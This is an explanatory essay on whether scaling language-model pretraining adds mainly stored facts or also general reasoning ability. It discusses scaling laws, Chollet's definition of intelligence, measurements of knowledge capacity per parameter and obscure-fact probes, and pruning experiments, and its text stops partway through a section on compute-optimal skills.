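# Whether more compute and internet data make AI models more intelligent or only more knowledgeable

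## What does scaling increase, and what would count as general intelligence?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training sets, and today's most capable models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make its predictions of the next word slightly better. For several years, the most dependable way to get a better model has been to scale up this process with more parameters, text and computing power.

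Almost everyone agrees that larger models score higher on most tests, but people disagree about whether these models only know more or have also become better at working out things that nobody wrote down. Forecasters need to know which, because more knowledge alone would speed up work whose solutions already exist in writing, but other work would need a model that is better at solving problems.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

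Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run. N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text, each about three quarters of an English word. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes. A rule of thumb connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the two within about ten per cent of each other.

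Their own model, Chinchilla, makes a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. An earlier model, Gopher, had used a similar amount of compute quite differently, on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. To find the best way of splitting a fixed budget, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

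L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, the loss, is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Both exponents are small, so halving the parameter term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

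Putting the two models into the formula gives these values:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited parameters, A/N^α | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from limited text, B/D^β | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher had too little training text for its size. Chinchilla's smaller number of parameters raised its loss slightly, but its additional training text lowered the loss by more. Such trade-offs between parameters and text work only up to a point. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a standard recommendation, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio holds under three different interpretations of the original parameter counts. The ratio is meant only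 to achieve the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train a small model on far more text than the ratio recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

The fitted numbers deserve some caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published coefficients fit it poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the data behind it well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger runs. Neither finding contradicts the general pattern of falling loss. The problem for forecasters is what L measures.

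### What a lower loss leaves open

L is an average over all tokens. The token that completes the name of Mongolia's capital counts as much as the token that completes the last step of a proof, so a fall in L could come from better prediction of either.

A model could also master a whole part of English with barely any change in its average error. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern imagines two models, one that guesses at random between "he" and "she" and one that always picks correctly. Their errors would differ by less than 0.02 bits per character (a different unit for the same kind of error).

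Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.06 below Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. The scores alone don't show what improved. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?*, a late-2023 debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic picks MMLU questions at random, including one about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. If most of the exam is like that, the gain may be in factual recall, which means answering from facts stored in the parameters without consulting a source.

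Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that are often confused. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as compute grows, which anyone can test by training a bigger model. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute the strong hypothesis in its usual form, because its proponents don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when. They also cite earlier work in which apparently sudden jumps in ability vanished when researchers gave credit for near misses instead of using all-or-nothing marking. Their criticism of the vague claim seems right, but it doesn't apply to a specific prediction made in advance, for instance that scores on knowledge questions will keep rising while scores on unfamiliar puzzles stay the same.

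### Pretraining, practice and time to think

All of this concerns pretraining, which is what "scaling" meant when Hoffmann and colleagues wrote their paper. The word now also covers two other ways of using compute, which C ≈ 6ND does not include.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code that has to pass tests. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Scaling up RLVR means using more problems and more attempts. The training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and the believer in *Will scaling work?* expected that a success rate of one in a hundred would be enough to start from. The sceptic replied that such training only draws out capabilities a model already has. They argued this before developers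 had released models with extensive RLVR training, so the exchange is more useful for framing the question than for answering it.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for instance to write out a long chain of reasoning. Because the parameters aren't adjusted, each token takes about 2N operations instead of the 6N needed in training. A model of Chinchilla's size that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a few billionths of its training compute.

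Whether scaling adds facts or ability depends on the stage being scaled. More pretraining usually means more text, which can add both, and telling them apart takes careful experiments. RLVR adds few facts, because a checker returns little beyond "right" or "wrong", but it is unclear whether the practice builds new methods or makes the model more reliable with old ones. Test-time compute adds nothing to what the model has learned, so if a model with no search tool solves more problems when given longer to work, it must be making better use of what it had already learned.

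Some of the disagreement about scaling is about which of these stages people mean. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the AI researcher François Chollet that believers in scale regard reinforcement learning and computation at test time as fairly straightforward additions to a big pretrained model. Chollet answered that adapting to the task at hand is the important part, not a detail to add later. If longer reasoning improved a model's performance, believers in scale would therefore count it as a success for scaling, while Chollet would see it as a sign that pretraining had not been enough.

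### Two ideas of general ability

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. The 1971 version of Cattell's theory of intelligence distinguishes crystallized ability, which is using knowledge and methods already learned, from fluid ability, which is solving unfamiliar problems without a learned method. A bookkeeper uses crystallized ability to reconcile accounts quickly and fluid ability to solve a new kind of logic puzzle.

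Crystallized ability includes methods as well as facts. A model that has learned the standard way to solve a word problem about fractions, and applies it to new numbers, has learned more than a fact, but it hasn't shown fluid ability. Much of what people loosely call reasoning in language models may be of this kind, which makes it hard to classify as either facts or intelligence.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes intelligence from knowledge by defining it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. To compare two systems, a tester gives them the same amount of practice on a range of tasks that neither could prepare for, makes sure they start with the same knowledge, and measures which becomes more skilled. The definition also accounts for how much the final test differs from the practice. Chollet argues that without these controls, a developer can reach almost any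 level of skill by using enough training data. He gives the example of chess. A person who plays well must have learned to, which shows an ability to learn many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. If an algorithm trains a network to play one game, the algorithm is the learning system and the frozen network is only a skill program. With language models, it is less obvious whether to grade the training process or the trained model. Pretraining is an extremely inefficient way to learn, since it takes trillions of tokens. But the trained model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters (in-context learning), so it might rate rather well as a learner itself.

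A rival definition is based on breadth of performance, regardless of how the system acquired it. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) go further and propose replacing "intelligence" with generality, roughly a model's average performance over the tasks that matter. They note that models which do better on ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark of novel visual puzzles, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that fluid ability exists, since voters' preferences don't measure that ability.

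A system can count as intelligent under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a model passes professional exams in law, medicine and chemistry after reading trillions of tokens, but needs thousands of practice games to learn an unfamiliar card game that a child learns in an afternoon. It is impressively general if judged by breadth of performance, but not very intelligent by Chollet's measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance definitions risk being so loose that existing systems already meet them, and that definitions like Chollet's risk rewarding skill at one class of abstract puzzle. Even a good score on a test of fluid ability may not show intelligence by Chollet's measure. When Patel brought up a small model that had done fairly well on ARC, Chollet objected that it had first trained on millions of generated ARC puzzles,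 so the score showed less than it seemed to. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

### Three versions of the claim

Chollet's position in 2024 comes closest to the view that scale adds only facts. He told Patel that enlarging a model's memory makes it more skilful and more useful without increasing its intelligence "one bit". He counted learned solution methods as part of that memory, so his claim covers more than facts. He agreed that bigger models pick up more general patterns of reasoning, but he didn't think that a larger stock of patterns amounted to general intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he later compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

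A forecaster who accepted this would expect exam scores to keep rising and models to take over more of the work that resembles what people have already written down. On truly new kinds of problems, bigger pretraining runs would add almost nothing, and progress would require a different method. Chollet also said he would change his mind if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are new relative to its training data.

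**Scaling adds both knowledge and intelligence, but knowledge faster.** In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model gains knowledge, and it becomes intelligent by forming internal circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too much on memory. He did not say which grows faster, so the claim that knowledge does needs separate evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that knowledge and intelligence can be separated so cleanly. He writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a person who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb".

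If this version is right, scores on unfamiliar problems should rise with pretraining, but more slowly than scores on knowledge tests. Someone who extrapolated from exam results would then predict too early a date for AI that can do research. A forecaster who accepted this version would also watch for small models that reason well and look up facts, since much of a large model's size would go to storing facts.

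**Gwern argues that scale adds general ability, and that facts are a by-product.** Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies and spelling, then which words go together, then grammar. Once it has learned these easy patterns, its remaining errors are in passages where good prediction requires keeping track of who is alive, knowing what a freezer does to ice cream, or following where an argument is heading. A model can store thousands of worked additions in less space than a general procedure for adding would take, but it cannot store all the arithmetic on the internet, so the procedure eventually becomes the more efficient way to predict. The model also learns facts because they help prediction too.

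Gwern had not found this convincing as pure theory, because a model might spend all its capacity on "absorbing more and more literal data and facts" and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The sceptic in *Will scaling work?* objects that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that having the finished theory did not make him more intelligent. On that view, a model full of compressed knowledge is the product of an intelligent process, but this does not show that the model itself is intelligent.

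Under this last version, a forecaster would expect performance on unfamiliar problems to improve with pretraining compute, though possibly late and unevenly, since models learn the deepest regularities last. The loss curve would then be a poor guide to when progress is ending, because each further 0.01 reduction in loss would take more compute than the one before but might also be more valuable.

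## Why would more internet text add mainly facts?

Grammar turns up in every sentence on the internet, while the year in which a particular bridge opened may turn up on a handful of pages. The argument that scale adds mainly facts starts from this difference in frequency:

1. Common patterns of language and reasoning recur constantly, so a model learns them early in pretraining.
2. Most of what the model hasn't yet learned is a long tail of facts, each of which appears only rarely.
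3. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact from other facts, so a model has to store each one separately, and that takes up room in its parameters.
4. Extra parameters and extra text therefore go mainly to rare facts.

The tail is long because of a regularity known as Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the thousandth most common item in a collection appears a thousandth as often as the most common one, and the millionth appears a millionth as often. Here is the law applied to facts, with invented numbers:

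| Rank of the fact | Mentions in a body of text | Mentions in ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000th | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000th | 1 | 10 |

Suppose a model learns a fact once it has seen it 1,000 times. From the smaller body of text it learns the million most common facts, and from the larger one it learns ten million, if it has enough parameters to hold them. The nine million new facts make up 90% of the facts in the second model, but together they are mentioned only about as often as the 900,000 facts ranked just above them. Learning them therefore lowers the model's average error by about as much as learning those 900,000 did, but takes ten times the storage. If models learn this way, most of a very large model consists of facts that rarely come up.

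### How many facts fit in a parameter?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much storage facts take. Nobody knows how many facts a real body of text contains, or how often each appears, so they invented people. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a working city. Everything was chosen at random except the working city, which was where the employer had its headquarters. They generated biographies using 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, so that a model would see the same facts many times but hardly ever the same paragraph. They then trained models from scratch only on these biographies, using sets of up to 20 million people.

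Facts chosen at random are easy to measure in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits, and an employer was one of 263, which takes about 8. Each person's details came to roughly 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The working city added nothing to that total, because a model that has stored the location of each employer's headquarters can derive the city from the employer. Real knowledge also contains many facts that a model can derive, which take up little of its capacity, and the long-tail argument is about the facts it can't derive.

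The researchers couldn't measure the stored bits directly, so they calculated the fewest bits a model must contain to predict the biographies as accurately as it did, and compared this number with the model's size. They found about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes and for several kinds of synthetic data. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store nearly four million of these biographies. The models could also learn to answer questions such as when a given person was born, so they hadn't simply memorized paragraphs.

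To store 2 bits per parameter, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording. When it saw each fact only 100 times, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. This matters because most facts on the internet appear rarely.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those texts contain about 20.5 billion words, but the number of bits of knowledge in those words is a rough judgement. Developers have built models a hundred times larger, and the larger ones do know more. If the judgement is anywhere near right, it is unclear why they would need the extra capacity.

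Part of the answer is that models learn facts much less efficiently from the internet than from a set of clean biographies. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with junk, so that only one training token in eight came from useful text. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models that got the same 100 exposures without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they had stored slightly less than the junk-free models had after 100. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, the twentyfold loss shrank to a twofold one. So the 14 billion bits are what a model could store under very good conditions, and a developer can sometimes get more knowledge into a model without making it bigger.

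The tail of rare facts also extends far beyond textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; this is Bojie Li, not Allen-Zhu's co-author Yuanzhi Li) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, the public database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, even after 100 passes through the data. It also cites a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from Morris and colleagues (2025), who trained models on random data. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only from memory.

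The two capacity figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is good agreement for such different methods. Both imply that a model can't come close to memorizing its training text. At the higher rate, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, could store about 250 billion bits. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a fifth of a bit per token, while specifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits.

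A model therefore has to be selective, so the argument is stronger for parameters than for text. Extra parameters add room for rare facts. Extra text repeats each fact more often, but if the number of parameters stays the same, more facts have to fit in the same space. Patterns that help with many passages then become relatively more valuable. Li reports that Morris and colleagues saw something similar in models that memorized until they were full and only then started to generalize. So more text probably adds mainly facts only if the model grows too.

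### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Li applied the same idea to real facts and to models that had already been released. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many are about when a university, museum or bridge opened. Others give a computer scientist's name, and the model must supply the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li left out questions that a model could answer by following a rule, such as arithmetic on years. Li also left out questions about AI researchers, because models answer those suspiciously well.

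Li set the levels using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Li then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download their parameters. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

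The gains were very uneven across the levels:

| Level | Smallest reference model that answers | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

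Small models already answer many of the easiest questions, and even the largest open models answer few questions about the most obscure facts, so extra size adds little at either extreme. In between, each increase in size lets models answer questions about rarer facts.

A subject's fame also didn't ensure that models knew every fact about it. For places and institutions with an entry in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, the models on average got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, with an entry in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but very few give the year it opened. The results for computer scientists were similar. Models recognized 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with more than 10,000, but citation measures explained only about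 a third of the differences between individuals. Models recognized people whose names were attached to widely used software far more often than their citations would suggest. Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a specific fact depends on how often that fact appears in text, although the study could only estimate this from stand-ins such as citations and page views.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many groups of parameters ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token. Across these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), because a fact takes up space even when the model isn't using it. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding that a model with 32 experts could store nearly as much per parameter as an ordinary model, even though it used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

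### Does better training fit in more facts?

Developers keep making models of a given size more capable. Researchers call this trend the "Densing Law" and estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this were true of everything a model can do, each fact would also take fewer parameters to store, which would weaken the argument that adding facts requires ever more parameters.

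Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by fitting their scores to both their size and their release date. If the law applied to facts, a newer model should have scored about 1.3 points higher for each month that separated it from an older model of the same size. The measured difference was 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li ran a similar comparison with the scores that developers had published for other tests:

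| Test | Models compared | R² between score and size | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version, with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Among models of the same size, scores rose faster on tests that required more reasoning. They rose about 24 points in a year on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on short factual questions. Li's explanation is that some of a model's parameters hold procedures, such as following instructions or working through a calculation, and better training can fit these into less space. Others hold facts, and each fact takes a minimum number of bits that no training method can reduce.

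If this is right, size can still matter when a small new model matches a large old one on an exam, contrary to the usual reading of such results. The exam may no longer depend much on the abilities that require a large model. The same result gives a good reason to build bigger models if the goal is for them to know more, but it also suggests that much of the recent progress in reasoning came from something other than size.

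The table shows that reasoning scores can rise at a fixed size, but not that they fail to rise when size increases. Larger models still tended to score higher on all four tests. During the period Li studied, developers added large amounts of RLVR and let models reason at length before answering, and both can raise a GPQA score without adding parameters. Developers may also have trained on material that resembled the tests.

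The study is a preprint by a single author, and several of its choices favour finding a strong link between factual knowledge and model size. The most serious is that Li dropped any question that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right, on the grounds that it was probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the questions. Some of them surely were ambiguous, but we would also expect small models to know some facts that larger ones don't if knowledge depended on something other than size, such as which websites a developer had included in the training text.

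Because of how Li defined the levels, the steepness of the fitted line also reflects the test's design more than how models learn. By construction, the smallest reference model answers the questions on one level out of seven, and the trillion-parameter model answers those on five. If both scored perfectly up to their own level and zero above it, the smaller would get 14% and the larger 71%. That 57-point difference over a 2,000-fold increase in size is about 17 points for each tenfold increase, and Li's line rises by 16. The more impressive result is that dozens of other models, from 19 developers, fall close to the same line, which the design doesn't guarantee. SimpleQA also offers some reassurance, since Li didn't choose its questions and the results were much the same, although it covered only ten models.

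The finding about release dates is harder to explain by the filter, but it may be distorted by how Li scores refusals. Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can score as if it knew less than it does. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have about a quarter of the effective size of Claude Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. If newer open models also refuse more often than older ones did, their refusals could hide a real improvement in storage. Li excluded models that refused excessively from the main comparison of 93 models, but the test of release dates used a wider set of 100.

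At the upper end of the margin of error, 0.33 points a month, a model could store as many facts as one about 1.8 times its size could a year earlier. The Densing Law would require a factor of nearly 11. The study therefore rules out a fall in the number of parameters needed to store facts anywhere near as fast as the law implies, but slower progress is still possible. The experiments with invented biographies give a reason to expect it, since more repetition and less junk data both increased how much a model of a given size could store.

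### From storage to intelligence

To draw conclusions about intelligence from results about storage, people add a claim about what models do with everything they have stored. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for example that training is very good at building crystallized ability from patterns in the data, and that this alone makes models surprisingly skilful at many tasks, while their fluid ability remains far below a human's. Two years earlier, its author had expected that a model with human-level scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, would be generally intelligent. Models then did very well on the SAT but were still mediocre at many other things.

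A model's high SAT scores are misleading for the same reason as the chess program's skill in Chollet's example. People have limited time to study and forget most of what they read, so someone who has mastered ten subjects is probably good at learning. A model trained on trillions of tokens did not have these limits, so anyone who judges it by human standards will overestimate how well it would handle something new.

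This version of the view is more moderate than the numbered argument. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* treats crystallized and fluid ability as a continuum and rejects the idea that models are just parrots. It also lists counterevidence, mainly that models seem to be improving in many areas at once, which would be strange if every skill needed its own training data. The author gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid ability will seriously slow AI progress compared with fast forecasts. The essay predicts that if progress depends on relevant data, models should improve unevenly, and most in the areas for which developers have chosen to collect or generate it. That pattern would distinguish this view from more optimistic ones.

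Karpathy's proposal to keep only a model's "cognitive core" starts from the same diagnosis. He hopes that a model that looked up rare facts instead of storing them would be much cheaper to run.

The storage measurements make this hope more plausible, but they don't show how large such a core would have to be. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies that required almost no reasoning, so their figure of 2 bits per parameter applies only to facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, but the division is conceptual. The study doesn't measure how many parameters belong to each group, so a core might take up a hundredth of a large model or half of it.

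### Predicting the culprit

The best reply to the long-tail argument is to accept nearly all of it but dispute what is in the tail. Gwern expected that once a model had learned the easy patterns, correcting its remaining errors would require understanding. A detective story illustrates this. In the last chapter, the inspector says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. Neither grammar nor, if the book is new, any stored fact can supply that name, so a model that predicts it reliably must have followed the clues.

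Some words are as rare and specific as the year a bridge opened, but predicting them takes reasoning. Examples appear in the last steps of proofs, in descriptions of how a change affects a long program, and in replies from people who have noticed a flaw in someone's argument. So after a model has learned the common patterns in internet text, its remaining errors come from gaps in reasoning as well as missing facts.

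A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that a model with little room should use it for facts before rarely needed inferences. Suppose that the training text has 10 trillion tokens and that one token in a million depends on a certain kind of inference, without which the model must guess among eight equally likely names. A correct inference saves 3 bits each time, or 30 million bits over the whole text. A fact that appears 1,000 times and saves 10 bits each time saves only 10,000 bits in total, but at 2 bits per parameter it occupies about five parameters, so it saves 2,000 bits per parameter. The inference would have to fit into 15,000 parameters to match that, which seems very small for a reasoning skill.

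As the model grows, the comparison changes because the common facts are already stored and only rarer ones remain. A fact that appears 100 times saves 1,000 bits and takes up about ten parameters at the lower storage rate for 100 exposures, so it saves only 100 bits per parameter. Compared with facts like this, the same inference would be worth learning as long as it took no more than 300,000 parameters. As the remaining facts get rarer, storing each one saves less, so a general skill becomes more worth learning. The numbers are made up, but the trend doesn't depend on them. It follows from the long-tail argument's own assumptions, and it gives some support to Gwern's expectation that reasoning would come late.

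A skill may be hard to learn through training even if it would improve a model's predictions. Storing one more fact always helps a little, but half of a deduction may not help at all. A model can also get better at guessing the murderer in a detective story without following any clues, by learning conventions such as that the culprit is seldom the first suspect. Each shortcut like this reduces the remaining error, which leaves less reward for learning to reason properly.

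The other objection is that the answer is often in the model's training data. The internet has many summaries and discussions of famous detective novels, so a model can get their endings right from memory. To find out whether it has reasoned, a tester would need stories that appeared after its training ended or that nobody has discussed. Nearly every reasoning test that uses published material has the same problem.

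The numbered argument assumes that reasoning consists of common patterns, which a model learns early. That is true of simple inferences, but some ways of solving problems are about as rare as the founding dates of small towns. A larger model is more likely to learn a trick that appears in a dozen mathematics papers. Chollet would call this a bigger collection of memorized methods, and he may be right. Still, a bigger collection of methods helps a model do more than recall facts, so "mainly facts" is a misleading description of it.

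### How much room does reasoning need?

Almost all the information in a language model comes from pretraining, and most of it is probably factual, but facts may not account for most of the improvement in what the model can do. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, another LessWrong post, makes this point with a comparison to software. Every fact takes up space, whether it is that Paris is in France or that a certain bakery is known for its buns. General methods of reasoning and learning may take up very little, since a person can write a program that trains a model by reinforcement learning in about 500 lines of Python. Yet a small change to those methods could affect everything the model does.

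The comparison is imperfect, because a 500-line training program relies on large software libraries and needs an enormous amount of computation before it produces anything intelligent. Nobody knows how compactly a neural network can represent a way of reasoning. But the example shows why the storage argument doesn't establish that scale adds little intelligence. If a model grows from 70 billion parameters to 700 billion, and 99% of the added parameters store rare facts, the other 1% is still 6.3 billion parameters. That is a lot of room if reasoning takes up little space. Most of the added parameters would hold facts, but the model might also have become much better at solving problems.

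Mowshowitz instead doubts that knowledge and intelligence can be cleanly separated, and some of Li's own results support him. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode in which they reason at length before answering. The mode adds no stored facts, so a test of storage alone should give the same score either way. On average the scores rose by only 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared for the most obscure questions, which fits the idea that reasoning can't produce a fact the model hasn't stored. But DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points, as much as a twelvefold increase in size would bring on Li's scale. Some of this may be a change in how readily the model attempts an answer. The rest suggests that the model had stored many facts it could recall only by reasoning, so even a test designed to isolate memory partly measures something else.

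Reasoning depends on knowledge in turn. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can't deduce it from the symptoms, and a model that has to look up every term in a question may not identify the right ones to look up. If Karpathy's core contained too few facts, it would fail at problems that a larger model solves. How many facts it should keep is an open question, and the answer probably differs between medicine and chess.

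*Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* treats the same entanglement as a defect that developers should fix. In its experiments with unusual programming languages, models had trouble transferring their reasoning to unfamiliar settings, and it suggests that this is because pretraining ties reasoning to particular knowledge. A model that learned to reason about loops by reading a great deal of Python, for example, may have learned something that works best in Python. Mowshowitz's human example, by contrast, suggests that useful thought requires knowledge. The two claims can both be true, since a model may need a good deal of knowledge to reason about anything and also have learned to reason in a way that depends too much on its training material.

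Counting stored bits can't show which of these effects is larger, because a model that reasons well and one that reasons badly could store the same number of facts in the same number of parameters. A problem with all the necessary facts in the prompt would distinguish the two models, because a larger memory would give no advantage.

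## Does reasoning improve with scale in the same way as recall?

Researchers have measured recall and reasoning separately, often with problems that supply the necessary facts in the prompt. When they change a model's size, its training text or the way its layers work, the two abilities usually don't change together. However, some of the tasks they count as reasoning are closer to careful reading.

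### Shrinking a model

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) examined what models lose when they are made smaller. The main method was pruning, which deletes parameters while keeping each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The four main models had between 13 and 33 billion parameters.

The recall tests were trivia questions, and the model was given no source. Other tests added a passage that contained the answer. A model could still ignore the passage and answer from memory, so the tests also included DisentQA, an existing set of questions whose passages give made-up answers. Only the made-up answers counted as correct. In the last group of tests, the model saw 32 lists of four whole numbers, each labeled by a hidden rule, and had to label a new list. Stored facts don't help with this task, so the model has to learn the rule from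 the examples.

The table shows how many parameters they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its starting value:

| Task | Removable share of parameters |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Other factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a source in the prompt | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a source in the prompt | 60% |
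| Questions whose source contradicts the real answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule from examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

Models that were small from the start showed the same pattern. In the OPT family, going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered performance on the memory questions by more than 5%. When the prompt included a source, even the 6.7-billion-parameter version stayed within 5% of the largest. All the OPT models were trained on the same amount of text, so they differed mainly in size.

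Jin and colleagues suspect that a model needs more storage to hold more facts, while a small set of parameters can act as a general procedure for learning from the prompt. If they are right, Karpathy's "cognitive core" could be much smaller than the models that now contain it.

The main weakness is the tasks. Copying an answer out of a passage and sorting lists of numbers are real skills, but neither needs a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The 5% tolerance is also generous. On a task with two labels, guessing is right half the time, so a model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 66.5% would be within the tolerance but would have lost more than a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues did make the linear task harder, until the models could barely learn it, and the pattern held. Their results are good evidence that smaller models can still use information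 in the prompt, but weak evidence about proofs or long programs.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Developers rarely change model size alone. Under C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget allows either a larger model or more training text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best split depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest error on the answers to knowledge questions and the size with the lowest error on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

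The best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for code.

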